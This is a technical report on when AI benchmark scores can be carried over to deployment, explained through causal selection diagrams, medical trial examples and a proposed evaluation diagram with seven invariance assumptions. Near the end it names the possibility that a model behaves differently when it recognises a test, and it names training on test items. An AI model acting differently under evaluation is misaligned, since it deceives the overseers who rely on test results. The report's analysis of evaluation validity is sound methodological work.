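# When Benchmark Scores Predict Deployment Performance: Transportability and Its Invariance Assumptions

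## Benchmark scores, deployment and the problem of carrying results over

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, used to measure and compare AI systems. Some benchmarks consist of exam questions, and others require a system to repair faulty software, find its way around a website or administer a computer from the command line. The result is usually one number, the share of tasks the system got right. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) describes how developers and regulators use such tests to decide whether a system is safe to deploy, and how firms use them to judge whether it can take over particular jobs. A *dangerous-capability evaluation* is a test of this kind that measures whether a model can do, or help people do, something that could cause severe harm, such as breaking into a power company's network or growing a pathogen.

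People who read a benchmark score usually want to know how the system will handle other tasks, in other software and with other people. The *source* is the setting where a result was measured, and the *target* is the setting where someone wants to apply it. A result is *transportable* if its value in the target can be computed from the source results and whatever can be observed in the target. In *External Validity*, the computer scientists Pearl and Bareinboim (2014) developed the theory of transportability for the general scientific problem of applying the effects found in an experiment to a population on which nobody has run it.

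Benchmarks began as a tool for funding research. After years of funding AI research that delivered far less than it promised, DARPA, the US defence research agency, adopted what became known as the Common Task Framework in the late 1980s. Researchers worked on one concrete problem with the same public data, and the agency judged their programs on data it had withheld. Scientists now cite benchmark scores as evidence of general abilities. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) traces this change and argues that a score alone supports only a modest conclusion, and that any stronger conclusion needs further assumptions.

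### What a score estimates

The tasks in a benchmark are a sample. A *task family* is the group they come from, meaning all the tasks that one rule would make or draw, such as fixing reported bugs in open-source Python projects. If a benchmark has $n$ tasks and $y_i$ is 1 when the scorer accepts the system's work on task $i$ and 0 otherwise, the score is

$$\hat{s} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i .$$

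This average estimates the system's mean success over the whole family. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions that together justify the estimate. The system must be independent of the test items, which rules out training on them. The items must be independent draws from a single distribution, and there must be enough of them. Weaker conditions are sometimes enough, but the error margins are then wider.

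"The system" here includes both the model and its *harness*. A harness is the software around a model in a test or a product: the prompts, tools, memory and limits on time or tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes). In tests of agents, Truong and Koyejo (2025), in *AI Measurement Science*, treat each combination of model and harness as a separate test-taker, because the harness's search strategy, tool use and error recovery contribute substantially to the result. Their table for SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs, has 134 such combinations as rows and 500 tasks as columns.

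A benchmark score also depends on the scorer. ImageNet, for years the leading test of image recognition, counted an answer as correct if the right label was among a model's five guesses, so a model could make four wrong guesses about a photograph and still get full marks. A score is therefore the mean success of one system, in one harness, on tasks drawn by one rule and judged by one scorer. Changing any of these changes the quantity the score estimates.

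A system that answers 430 of 500 questions correctly scores 86%. The standard error is $\sqrt{0.86 \times 0.14 / 500}$, about 1.6 percentage points, so a 95% confidence interval runs roughly from 83% to 89%. *New Report*, published in February 2026 by NIST, the US standards institute, distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, which is performance on the exact questions in the benchmark, from *generalized accuracy*, which is performance on the wider stock of similar questions. An evaluator might want an interval for either. The interval for generalized accuracy is wider because the benchmark's makers might have picked other questions. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, NIST found pairs of models that may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

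### New items, new families and deployment

Generalized accuracy still concerns only questions of the same kind. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, distinguishes the inference to new items under the same rule from two that go further, to a new population of tasks and to what happens after people review and use the output. Each inference needs its own evidence.

With 50,000 questions instead of 500, the interval around 86% would shrink to about 0.3 points either side. The extra questions would not improve a prediction about an unseen family. That prediction depends on the sample of families, and a benchmark of 50,000 Python bugs contains only one. Stanford University's *Validity*, a textbook chapter, describes an imagined coding benchmark whose makers copied the items from a popular tutorial site. The rankings hardly change between runs, and the benchmark passes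 every internal check. But the top models are the ones that trained on the site, so the scores reflect memorised solutions. Adding more items from the same site would make the scores more precise but leave the conclusion wrong.

Deployment changes more than the tasks. Reynolds describes any empirical result by five fields: the object tested, the population of cases, the conditions, the outcome recorded and the period. All five may differ between a benchmark and a law firm's use of the model. In the firm, the object is the model together with a legal database and a lawyer who checks the draft, and the outcome is a defect in the finished memo.

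In one of Reynolds's constructed cases, two sound results do not establish that a firm's reviewed memos will be reliable. A model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when the test supplies the legal materials. In a separate study, lawyers catch 99% of the invented citations in drafts from a product that searches for its own materials. Suppose that the product misses the controlling case on one request in five, that nothing in the draft reveals the gap, and that the lawyers' instructions do not require a fresh search. A fifth of the memos are then wrong even though both results are correct, because the benchmark did not test search and the review study did not count omissions.

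Something similar happened with commercial legal research tools. Vendors advertised them as free of hallucinations (invented content) because they drew on trusted databases, without observing whether the tools hallucinated. Reynolds cites a preregistered evaluation by Magesh and colleagues that found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries for both the LexisNexis and the Thomson Reuters tools.

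### Levels, rankings and effects

People also want to carry over different quantities, and some carry over better than others. A *level* is a success rate, such as 86%. A *ranking* is the order in which a test places several systems. An *effect* is the difference that a change makes. The effect that matters most in safety work is *uplift*, the difference that access to an AI system makes to what a person achieves.

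Score levels can shift even when a test changes only slightly. Freiesleben and Zezulka recount how Recht and colleagues rebuilt the ImageNet test set in 2019, following the original collection procedure as closely as they could. Existing models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new images, but their order stayed the same. Newer tests of AI agents show a similar pattern. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) reports that scores on held-out tasks differed from scores on public tasks by 2.7 points on average. The two rankings agreed with a Kendall's $\tau$ of 0.87, where 1 means an identical order, so about one in fifteen pairs of the 25 ranked systems changed order. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) reports a larger difference in a planning competition, where private scores were 11.3 points below public ones on average, although the rankings still correlated.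 The public ranking was coarse, since the 20 teams had only eight distinct scores.

Those comparisons mostly stay close to the original family, and results across families are mixed. Freiesleben and Zezulka report that sixteen ImageNet models kept almost the same order on other image-recognition tasks. For agents, *Beyond Static Leaderboards* cites an analysis of six dissimilar benchmarks by Bandel and colleagues, in which rank correlations ranged from 0.32 to 0.85. At the low end of that range, the ranking on one benchmark is a poor guide to the ranking on another.

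A ranking is also not enough for some decisions. A buyer can use it to choose between two products, but a regulator can't use it to judge whether a model gives real help to someone making a weapon, because the ranked models may all be harmless or all be dangerous.

Measuring uplift requires a comparison group, so a high success rate among people using AI does not establish it. If novices complete a laboratory task 20% of the time unaided and 35% of the time with a model, while experts manage 80% and 82%, the experts have the higher success rate but the novices have the larger uplift, 15 points against 2. A harder version of the task that lowered both novice rates by ten points would leave their uplift unchanged, while one that halved both rates would also halve the uplift. Carrying an effect over to a new setting therefore requires an assumption about how that setting changes the success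 rates of both the aided and unaided groups. An assumption that is good enough for carrying over a ranking may be too weak for carrying over the size of an effect.

### Why "the score if we ran this model here" is a causal question

Statements about what would happen if someone changed something are causal, and data on what did happen can answer them wrongly. Take a school where pupils who struggle are more likely to get a tutor. Of 100 pupils, half struggle and half do not, and the exam results (invented for the example) are these:

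| Pupils | Passed, with a tutor | Passed, without a tutor |
|---|---|---|
| Struggling | 20 of 40 | 3 of 10 |
| Not struggling | 9 of 10 | 32 of 40 |
| All | 29 of 50 | 35 of 50 |

Overall, 58% of tutored pupils passed, against 70% of untutored pupils, yet the tutored pupils did better in each row. The totals are misleading because struggling affects both who gets a tutor and who passes. A shared cause of this kind is called a *confounder*.

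A *causal graph* represents such a story with arrows from each variable to the variables it directly affects. Here, arrows run from struggling to both tutoring and passing, and from tutoring to passing. Each variable has an underlying equation that gives its value as a function of its direct causes and of background factors outside the graph. A missing arrow from one variable to another means that the first is assumed to have no direct effect on the second.

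Pearl's *do-operator* expresses an intervention on this model. To work out $do(\text{tutor})$, one deletes the equation that decides who gets a tutor, gives every pupil a tutor, and leaves all the other equations as they were. In the graph, the arrow from struggling to tutoring disappears. If struggling is the only confounder, the result follows from the pass rates in the two rows, weighted by how common each kind of pupil is:

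$$P(\text{pass} \mid do(\text{tutor})) = 0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.9 = 0.70 .$$

The same calculation without tutors gives $0.5 \times 0.3 + 0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.55$. Tutoring everyone would raise the pass rate by 15 percentage points, although the plain comparison made tutors look harmful. The plain comparison estimates $P(\text{pass} \mid \text{tutor})$, the pass rate among pupils who happened to have a tutor.

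Companies face the same problem when they compare models using their own logs. Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation*, describe a router, a program that sends each user's query to one of several models. If the router sends the harder queries to the larger model, the larger model can look worse in the logs for the same reason that tutors did. The developer wants to know what the average outcome would have been if *every* query arriving in the target had gone to model $m$. In the notation above, this is $E[Y \mid do(M = m)]$, where $Y$ is the outcome and $M$ is the choice of model.

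A benchmark avoids that trouble when the evaluator runs every model on every task, since task difficulty then has no influence on which model gets which task. Truong and Koyejo still class most leaderboards as reports of mere association. That is fair when people read the scores as evidence of ability, because a model that has seen the test items can score well without having the ability. The harness can also confound a comparison of models, for instance when the most skilled teams all build their agents on the same model. Even an experiment without these problems estimates the causal effect of the model only in the source. The target has its own mix of tasks, harness and users, so $do(M = m)$ may give a different result there.

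### Threats and licences

The traditional terms for these two problems are internal and external validity. A study has *internal validity* if its conclusion holds in the setting where the researchers ran it, and *external validity* if the conclusion also holds for other people, settings and times. The same flaw can damage either one, depending on what the score is meant to measure. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) gives the example of a token limit that cuts an agent off. If the score is meant to measure what the agent is capable of, the limit makes the measurement invalid. If it is meant to measure one model in one harness with one budget, the score is correct but may not hold for a customer with a different budget.

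Pearl and Bareinboim complain that the literature on external validity consists mostly of threats, or explanations of what might go wrong when someone generalises. Researchers rarely state the "licensing assumptions", the conditions under which the generalisation would be sound. Pearl and Bareinboim suggest this is partly because listing threats makes a researcher look prudent, while stating an assumption may look like endorsing it, and more explicit assumptions attract more criticism. Researchers therefore "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private". Assumptions are also harder to express, because threats can be described in plain English but assumptions need a formal language that can describe two environments and the differences between them.

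*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns about convenience samples, short artificial tasks, deployment settings that differ from the study's, and systems that change quickly. It recommends treating a single study's findings as evidence about one specific configuration. The warnings are sound, but a reader who took the recommendation literally could hardly use a trial for any decision, because no deployment matches the trial's configuration exactly.

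A licensing assumption for a coding benchmark could be that, at any given level of difficulty, the system succeeds as often on a customer's bugs as on the benchmark's, and only the mix of difficulties differs. This may well be false, but it is specific enough to test on a few dozen of the customer's bugs. If it holds, we can calculate the customer's success rate with the same kind of weighted average as in the school example. Pearl and Bareinboim's *selection diagrams* are causal graphs with extra marks for whatever may differ between source and target. They can be used to write down such assumptions and work out which results those assumptions license.

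## How selection diagrams decide whether a result can be carried over

Pearl and Bareinboim explain their theory with the example of applying the results of a randomised trial in Los Angeles to New York. The trial estimates $P(y \mid do(x))$, the distribution of an outcome $y$ when everyone receives treatment $x$. They call this distribution the causal effect of the treatment, although it doesn't compare outcomes with and without treatment. The goal is to find the same distribution for New York, written $P^*(y \mid do(x))$, where the asterisk marks the target population. Nobody has run the trial in New York, but there are ordinary records of its residents, the treatments they choose and their outcomes.

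### One trial, three formulas

Suppose that the cities differ only in age. With invented numbers, 50% of people over fifty and 70% of younger people recover under treatment in Los Angeles, where half the population is over fifty. The average there is 60%. In New York, 70% of people are over fifty. If people of the same age respond alike in both cities, the New York figure is $0.7 \times 0.5 + 0.3 \times 0.7 = 0.56$. In general, with $z$ for age,

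$$P^*(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_z P(y \mid do(x), z)\, P^*(z).$$

This is a *transport formula*, an equation for computing the target result from source and target data. The results for each age group come from the trial, and the weights come from New York's records.

Now suppose the data include language skill but not age. Language skill doesn't affect who takes the treatment or who recovers, but older people tend to have more of it. The recorded figures are the same as before. In Los Angeles, 50% of people with strong skills and 70% of the rest recover. The share of people with strong skills is 50% in Los Angeles and 70% in New York. The Los Angeles figures could arise if half of the city's residents are older, 40% of older and 80% of younger residents recover, and 75% of older and 25% of younger residents have strong skills.

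New York might have more skilled speakers because its residents learn earlier. If its age mix is the same as in Los Angeles, the recovery rate is still 60%. Or New York might have the same skills at each age but a population that is 90% older people, in which case the rate is $0.9 \times 0.4 + 0.1 \times 0.8 = 0.44$.

| Recorded variable | Why New York differs | Recovery if all New Yorkers took the treatment |
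|---|---|---|
| Age | More older people | 56% |
| Language skill | People learn earlier, same ages | 60% |
| Language skill | More older people, same skill at each age | 44% |

The trial results and the 70% share are the same in every row. Reweighting by the recorded variable always gives 56%, which is correct only when that variable is age. Reweighting fails for language skill because people with the same skill can differ in age between the two cities. In Los Angeles 75% of skilled speakers are older, but in the last row of the table 96% are. Pearl and Bareinboim make the general point that any distribution of treatment, outcome and recorded variable that fits the language story also fits the age story, even though the two stories require different formulas.

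Their remaining example has a biomarker between treatment and outcome, such as cholesterol between a drug and heart disease. Suppose the drug brings cholesterol down in 80% of people in the Los Angeles trial, and that under the drug 90% of those with low cholesterol stay healthy, against 40% of the others. The average is 80%. In New York only half the people who take the drug have low cholesterol. If the cities differ only in how cholesterol responds to the drug, the formula is

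$$P^*(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_z P(y \mid do(x), z)\, P^*(z \mid x),$$

which gives $0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.65$. The weights come from New Yorkers who take the drug. Weights from the whole city would be wrong, since most residents don't take it and their cholesterol reflects that. The formula also requires that no hidden factor affects both taking the drug and cholesterol. If people with stubbornly high cholesterol are the ones who seek the drug, the New York records understate what it does, and a second trial measuring only cholesterol would be needed.

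### Drawing the differences

A *selection diagram* records which of these stories the analyst believes. It starts from a causal graph that both populations share. Wherever a variable's mechanism may differ between them, the analyst adds a *selection node*, a square marked $S$ with an arrow into that variable. The mechanism consists of the variable's equation and the distribution of the background factors in it. If a variable has no selection node, the analyst is assuming that its mechanism is the same in both populations. These are the *invariance assumptions* that justify carrying a result over.

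In the age example, arrows run from age to treatment and outcome, from treatment to outcome, and from the selection node $S$ to age. In the language example, arrows run from unmeasured age to skill, treatment and outcome. $S$ points to skill if New Yorkers acquire it earlier, and to age if the city's population is older. In the biomarker example, $S$ points to cholesterol.

Moving from one city to the other now amounts to changing the value of $S$:

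$$P^*(y \mid do(x)) = P(y \mid do(x), s^*).$$

An effect is transportable if, in every model that fits the diagram, the source's trial and records, together with the target's records, determine its value in the target. To show that an effect is not transportable, one has to find two models that fit the diagram and match on all of those data but give different values for the effect.

An effect is *trivially transportable* if the target's own records are enough to compute it. This happens when the graph is just $X \rightarrow Y \leftarrow S$, because nothing confounds treatment and outcome, so $P^*(y \mid do(x)) = P^*(y \mid x)$ and the trial is unnecessary. An effect is *directly transportable* if it is the same in both populations, like the 60% recovery rate when New Yorkers differ only in learning languages earlier. If every variable has a selection node, the populations share no mechanism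 and only trivial transport is possible.

### S-admissible sets

To find out whether a difference between the cities can affect the outcome, we trace the paths from $S$ to $Y$. A path is any sequence of connected arrows, whichever way they point. A set of variables *blocks* a path in either of two situations:

- The path contains a variable from the set with at least one of its arrows on the path pointing away from it, as in $S \rightarrow Z \rightarrow Y$ when $Z$ is in the set.
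- Two arrows on the path meet head to head at a variable, as in $S \rightarrow Z \leftarrow A$, and neither that variable nor anything it affects is in the set.

A set of variables that blocks every path between two others *d-separates* them, which makes them independent once we hold the set fixed. Head-to-head arrows have their own rule because holding a common effect fixed makes its causes dependent. For example, two coin tosses are independent, but once we know that at least one came up tails, we can infer that the second was tails if we learn that the first was heads.

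A set $Z$ is *S-admissible* if $Z$ together with $X$ d-separates $Y$ from the selection nodes after we delete all arrows into $X$, as the do-operator requires. Pearl and Bareinboim's Theorem 2 states that if $Z$ is S-admissible, the effect within each level of $Z$ is the same in both populations. The proof takes one step. The first rule of the do-calculus, Pearl's set of rules for rewriting expressions that contain $do$, allows us to drop an observation that is d-separated from the outcome in the graph without arrows into $X$. Applied to $s^*$, it gives

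$$P^*(y \mid do(x), z) = P(y \mid do(x), z, s^*) = P(y \mid do(x), z).$$

Under Corollary 1, the average effect is transportable by the reweighting formula from the age example if an observed set of pre-treatment variables is S-admissible. We average the equation above over the target's values of $z$, using the weights $P^*(z)$ because treatment can't change these variables.

The test reproduces the answers in the table. When age is recorded, the only open path is $S \rightarrow \text{age} \rightarrow Y$, and holding age fixed blocks it. When language skill is recorded and $S$ points to skill, the path is $S \rightarrow \text{skill} \leftarrow \text{age} \rightarrow Y$. Two arrows meet at skill, so the path is blocked as long as we do not hold skill fixed. The empty set is therefore S-admissible and the trial average carries over unchanged, but reweighting by skill opens the path and introduces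 an error. When $S$ points to age instead, holding skill fixed does not block $S \rightarrow \text{age} \rightarrow Y$. Holding age fixed would block it, but age was not measured.

Corollary 2 shows that the selection node $S$ can be ignored in a diagram with $X \rightarrow Y$, a hidden common cause of both, and $S$ pointing only to $X$. New Yorkers may be much more willing to take the treatment than Angelenos, and for different reasons, but this difference does not matter because randomisation in the trial removed the influence of whatever leads people to choose treatment.

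### Variables that the treatment changes

Cholesterol is not a pre-treatment variable, so Corollary 1 does not cover it. Theorem 3 extends the method by giving three conditions, any one of which makes the average effect transportable.

One sufficient condition for transporting an effect is that it is trivially transportable, as in $X \rightarrow Y \leftarrow S$. Another is that some set $Z$ is S-admissible and the effect of treatment on $Z$ is also transportable. The biomarker diagram, where $Z$ is cholesterol, satisfies the second condition. It has $X \rightarrow Z \rightarrow Y$, a direct arrow $X \rightarrow Y$, a hidden common cause of $X$ and $Y$, and $S \rightarrow Z$. Holding cholesterol fixed blocks the path from $S$ to $Y$, and New York's records give the drug's effect on cholesterol. If diet affected both cholesterol and heart disease and nobody recorded it, holding cholesterol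 fixed would open the path $S \rightarrow Z \leftarrow \text{diet} \rightarrow Y$, and cholesterol would no longer be S-admissible.

The remaining condition applies when treatment and outcome are independent once we hold some set $W$ fixed, and the effect of treatment on $W$ is transportable. Take $X \rightarrow W \rightarrow Y$, with a hidden common cause of $X$ and $W$ and with $S \rightarrow Y$. The trial gives the effect of treatment on $W$, which is the same in both cities, and the New York records show how often each value of $W$ leads to the outcome there:

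$$P^*(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_w P(w \mid do(x))\, P^*(y \mid w).$$

In this case the result carries over even though the cities differ in the mechanism that produces the outcome. The test is recursive, because showing that an effect on $Z$ or $W$ is transportable may require applying the same theorem again. In one of Pearl and Bareinboim's larger diagrams, applying it several times produces a formula that omits two of the variables, so nobody needs to measure them in either place.

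### A diagram that no formula can rescue

Now let $S$ point to $Y$, with $X \rightarrow Y$ and a hidden common cause $U$ of treatment and outcome. The trial result may not carry over directly because the outcome's mechanism may differ in the target, and the target's own records can't replace the trial because they are confounded. In *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results*, Bareinboim and Pearl (2013) construct two models to prove that no transport formula exists.

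In both models, $U$ is a fair coin toss, and people left to themselves take the treatment exactly when the coin shows heads. In the source, a person in either model recovers only if they are treated after tails or untreated after heads. In the target, people in Model 1 recover if they are treated after heads or untreated after tails, while everyone in Model 2 recovers.

| Share who recover | Model 1 | Model 2 |
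|---|---|---|
| Source, ordinary records | 0% | 0% |
| Source, either arm of the trial | 50% | 50% |
| Target, ordinary records | 100% | 100% |
| Target, if everyone had to take the treatment | 50% | 100% |

The models match on everything anyone could observe and differ on the quantity we want. More data of the same kinds would not help.

An effect can be transportable even if it fails the conditions of Theorem 3. Bareinboim and Pearl developed an algorithm that finds a formula whenever one exists. It splits the effect into smaller pieces and tries to carry each one over directly or compute it from the target's records. When it fails, the diagram contains an *s-hedge*, which is a pair of nested groups of variables connected by hidden common causes. Both groups lead towards the outcome, and a selection node points into each. Only the larger group includes the treatment. In the coin example,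 the groups are $\{X, Y\}$ and $\{Y\}$. An effect is transportable exactly when the diagram contains no s-hedge for it or for any part of it. An s-hedge can be well upstream of the outcome.

An analyst may still have options when a result can't be carried over by the diagram alone. *Generalizability in Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, 2014) extends the method to several source populations and gives cases where combining pieces from two sources is enough, although neither source is enough alone. *Generalizing experimental findings* (2022) discusses strategies for cases where no reweighting set exists, including using proxies for unmeasured variables. Some data also narrow the answer to a range. The diagram doesn't specify the form of the equations, so an analyst who knows how the causes combine may still be able to carry the result over.

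### The same conditions in epidemiology

Epidemiologists usually express these ideas with *potential outcomes*. $Y^x$ is the outcome a person would have under treatment $x$, whether or not they receive it. In *Generalizing causal inferences from randomized trials*, Dahabreh, Robins and colleagues (2019) consider a trial whose participants come from a larger group of eligible people. When taking part has no effect of its own, carrying the result over to the whole group requires three conditions:

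- *Consistency*: the outcome of a participant who received $x$ is the $Y^x$ that the question is about. This fails if the treatment comes in different versions, for instance if a surgical trial uses only hospitals that do many such operations and so get better results.
- *Exchangeability*: among people with the same covariates $z$ (recorded characteristics such as age), $Y^x$ has the same distribution inside and outside the trial.
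- *Overlap*: every combination of covariates in the target has some chance of appearing in each arm of the trial.

Exchangeability between populations and overlap together yield the reweighting formula. *Effect heterogeneity and variable selection for standardizing causal effects* (Huitfeldt, Swanson and colleagues, 2016) shows that, for pre-treatment covariates, exchangeability is the same condition as S-admissibility. However, a selection diagram does not show whether there is overlap. If nobody over eighty joined the Los Angeles trial, the diagram may still justify reweighting by age, but the trial has no result for that group.

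Consistency also rules out interference between people. Dahabreh and colleagues give the example of a job-training programme that raises the incomes of a few hundred trainees. If everyone took it, trained workers would be plentiful and the gain in income would shrink.

Taking part in a trial can itself change outcomes. Dahabreh and colleagues discuss a comparison of two operations for obesity. An invitation to join might make people more aware of the risks of obesity and lead them to exercise. Participants also attend regular clinic visits, where staff may suggest changes to their diet. The extra attention may lead them to report a better quality of life. Another trial randomised whether people were asked for informed consent, then gave them all a placebo sleeping pill. Those who had not been asked reported sleeping better. By contrast, a study of mailed vaccination reminders used routine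 insurance records, and the employees studied did not know they were in a trial, so participation could hardly have affected them except through the letters.

When participation in the trial affects the outcome, reweighting estimates what would happen if everyone got both the treatment and the trial's procedures. The effect of the treatment alone remains unknown. Dahabreh and colleagues point out that selection diagrams don't address this, because they don't represent interventions on the selection nodes. An analyst could add participation as an ordinary variable with an arrow to the outcome, but it has one value for everyone in the trial and another for everyone outside, so no choice of weights can separate its effect from the treatment's.

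### How much the analyst has to know

The reliability of a selection diagram depends on how well the analyst knows where two populations differ. Pearl and Bareinboim concede that this demands more than drawing a causal graph for one population. But they argue that any causal conclusion from observational data already relies on judgements about omitted factors, and that nobody can justify carrying a result over without such knowledge. They add that the analysis is worth doing even with partial knowledge, because it identifies what one would need to know and how sensitive the conclusion is to the gaps.

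Huitfeldt and colleagues think reweighting a result usually demands too much, because one must account for every cause of the outcome whose distribution differs between the populations. They find the assumption that this has been done believable when investigators drew the sample themselves with known probabilities, but much less so otherwise. Data can contradict the assumption. If it holds and the comparison is unconfounded, untreated people with the same covariates should do equally well in both populations. Worse outcomes in the target population than its covariates predict suggest that something is missing from the diagram.

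*Transportability without Graphs* (2025) proposes a Bayesian method for finding S-admissible sets when the graph is unknown, which may reduce the burden. The language example shows a limit on what such a method can learn, because records without age fit causal stories that require different formulas. Pearl and Bareinboim's reply seems right, because someone who reweights without a diagram makes the same assumptions without writing them down. But writing the assumptions down does not make them true, and in medicine the list of causes that differ between populations is often long and partly unknown.

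### Effects that are stable when outcomes are not

In *Effect heterogeneity and external validity in medicine*, Huitfeldt (2019) accepts the mathematics of selection diagrams but also objects that the approach carries over the outcomes of treated people and ignores how they compare with the control group. Suppose a trial in men finds that homeopathy has no effect on heart disease. To extend this finding to women, an analyst using a selection diagram would have to measure every cause of heart disease that differs between the sexes. Most doctors would instead carry over the size of the effect, which here is zero.

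When the effect isn't zero, the prediction depends on how one measures its size. Huitfeldt imagines a Russian trial of Russian roulette in which 1% of the control group and 18% of the players die within a year. In Norway 0.5% of people die in a year, and nobody plays. The predicted death rate if all Norwegians played once a year would be:

| Measure assumed equal in both countries | Value in Russia | Prediction for Norway |
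|---|---|---|
| Risk ratio (deaths with play ÷ deaths without) | 18 | 9% |
| Odds ratio | 21.7 | 9.8% |
| Survival ratio (survivors with play ÷ survivors without) | about 5/6 | 17.1% |
| Risk difference | 17 points | 17.5% |

Only the survival ratio has a physical meaning, since five of the revolver's six chambers are empty. To rely on it, we need to know whether Norwegian revolvers also have six chambers, but we don't need to know why Norwegians live longer.

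In *Generalizing Experimental Results by Leveraging Knowledge of Mechanisms*, Cinelli and Pearl (2020) reply that a selection diagram can handle the case once it includes what we know about the game. They move the trial to Los Angeles, where 1% of the control group and 17.5% of the players die, and ask about New York, where 5% die without playing. A simple diagram has $X \rightarrow Y \leftarrow S$, and nobody in New York plays, so its records contain no players to learn from. Cinelli and Pearl then split the causes of death into poor health $H$ and bad luck with the revolver $B$, and write

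$$Y = H \text{ or } (X \text{ and } B).$$

The selection node points to $H$ but not to $B$, and the two causes are independent, so the game kills the same share of people who would survive without playing in both cities. In Los Angeles this share is $(0.175 - 0.01)/0.99 = 1/6$. The prediction for New York is the 5% who would die anyway plus a sixth of the other 95%, or 20.8%.

The survival ratio gives the same answer, so the two sides agree on the prediction. Huitfeldt is right that a diagram of arrows alone would not give this result. Cinelli and Pearl get it from the "or" in the equation, which adds knowledge about how the causes combine. Their version has the advantage of showing when the shortcut fails, for example if people in poor health also handle the revolver differently, so that $H$ and $B$ are no longer independent.

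A further trial can test the assumption. Suppose that in Chicago 10% of people die without playing and 25% die when they play. Combined with the Los Angeles results, these figures imply that the game kills a sixth of those who would otherwise live and saves nobody. If Chicago's death rate without play were 5% instead, the same calculation would give a negative probability, so the assumption that the cities share these probabilities would be false.

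Reasoning similar to that in the revolver example applies to some treatments. *Shall we count the living or the dead?* (2021) derives conditions under which the survival ratio is stable for treatments that raise a risk and the risk ratio is stable for those that lower it. The odds ratio is less dependable. *Does your cost-effectiveness model answer the question of interest?* (2026) explains that it can differ between populations even after an analyst holds fixed everything that modifies the effect, because it also depends on other causes of the outcome.

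Cinelli and Pearl tried the approach on three trials of vitamin A for young children, in Aceh and West Java in Indonesia and in Sarlahi in Nepal. Mortality without supplements was about 1.1% in Aceh and 4.6% in West Java. They used the Aceh trial and West Java's control group, and assumed that vitamin A kills no one, to predict that 96.7% of treated children in West Java would survive. The West Java trial found 96.8%. They then used both Indonesian trials, without that assumption, to predict 98.9% survival in Sarlahi, and the prediction matched the trial.

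High survival rates make such predictions look easier than they are, so the deaths are more informative. Based on the trials' counts, mortality was 27% lower with supplements in Aceh, 30% lower in West Java and 29% lower in Sarlahi. The absolute reduction varied much more, from 0.3 percentage points in Aceh to 1.4 in West Java, so applying Aceh's figure to West Java would have badly underestimated the benefit there. Three trials of one supplement are a small test, and the model assumes that vitamin A might prevent any of the deaths. Cinelli and Pearl show that the invariance fails when the model includes causes of death that vitamin A cannot affect, and they advise caution where measles and diarrhoea are not the main causes of death.

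## The invariance assumptions behind a benchmark score

An AI evaluation resembles the Los Angeles trial. The choice of model corresponds to the treatment, the benchmark to Los Angeles, and the deployment to New York. To use a benchmark score to predict deployment performance, an analyst needs a selection diagram showing what affects a model's output and what the output affects. The diagram below is original to this report. It follows Pearl and Bareinboim's rules, but their paper does not discuss AI evaluation, and another analyst might reasonably draw it differently.

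### The evaluation diagram

The table lists the variables, the direct causes of each, and the differences between benchmark and deployment that call for a selection node.

| Variable | Arrows come from | What may differ in deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Model, $M$ | none | A newer build under the same name |
| Harness, $H$ | none | Other prompts, tools or token limits |
| Recorded task features, $Z$ | none | More hard tasks, other languages |
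| The model's reading of its situation, $R$ | $M, H, Z$ | Fewer signs of a test |
| Output, $O$ | $M, H, Z, R$ | Nothing further |
| What people do with the output, $D$ | $O, Z$ | People check it, edit it or ignore it |
| Real outcome, $Y$ | $O, D, Z$ | The same output does more or less good |
| Recorded score, $V$ | $O, Z$ | A different scorer, or none |

Tasks also have unrecorded features, $U$, such as a misleading bug report. These can affect every variable from $R$ downwards, and they have a selection node too. $U$ also includes whether the model was previously trained on an item, although that depends on the model's training as well as the item.

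The output is the only variable without a selection node. A company can run an exact copy of the model that an evaluator tested, and if the copy runs in the same harness on the same task and interprets its situation in the same way, its outputs have the same distribution as in the evaluation. Medicine has no such guarantee, because New Yorkers' bodies may respond to a drug differently for reasons nobody knows.

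The recorded score and the real outcome are correlated only because both depend on the output and the task, as when the same patch passes a unit test and fixes a customer's problem. No arrow runs from the score to the outcome.

### Seven assumptions

The analyst wants $E^*[Y \mid do(m,h)]$, the success rate in deployment if model $m$ in harness $h$ handled every task. As long as the choice of system doesn't affect which tasks arrive, we can split this rate by task features:

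$$E^*[Y \mid do(m,h)] = \sum_z E^*[Y \mid do(m,h), z]\, P^*(z).$$

The benchmark gives a different quantity, $E[V \mid do(m,h), z]$, which is the average score on benchmark tasks with features $z$. Putting it into the formula produces a *deployment-weighted score*:

$$\sum_z E[V \mid do(m,h), z]\, P^*(z).$$

This score equals the success rate in deployment if seven assumptions hold.

1. *Same system*: $(m^*, h^*) = (m, h)$. The deployment runs the model and harness that the evaluator tested. Otherwise the analyst needs a separate model of how the change alters success at each $z$.
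2. *S-admissible features*: $Y \perp S \mid Z$ in the diagram once the evaluator sets $M$ and $H$. Among tasks with the same recorded features, success does not depend on whether a task comes from the benchmark or from deployment.
3. *Overlap*: $P(z) > 0$ wherever $P^*(z) > 0$. Every kind of task in deployment also occurs in the benchmark.
4. *The score tracks the outcome*: $E[V \mid do(m,h), z] = E[Y \mid do(m,h), z]$. On benchmark tasks of each kind, the scorer accepts as large a share of the work as would really succeed.
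5. *Same use*: $P^*(d \mid o, z) = P(d \mid o, z)$. People do the same things with a given output as in the test, or someone measures what they do in the target. An automatic benchmark in effect assumes that people use every output unchanged.
6. *No acting on the test*: $P(o \mid do(m,h,r), z)$ is the same for every $r$. The model behaves alike whether it takes a task for a test or for real work.
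7. *Unlearned items*: $P(o \mid do(m,h), z)$ is the same for the benchmark's items as for fresh ones. Nobody trained the model on the items or adjusted the system until it did well on them.

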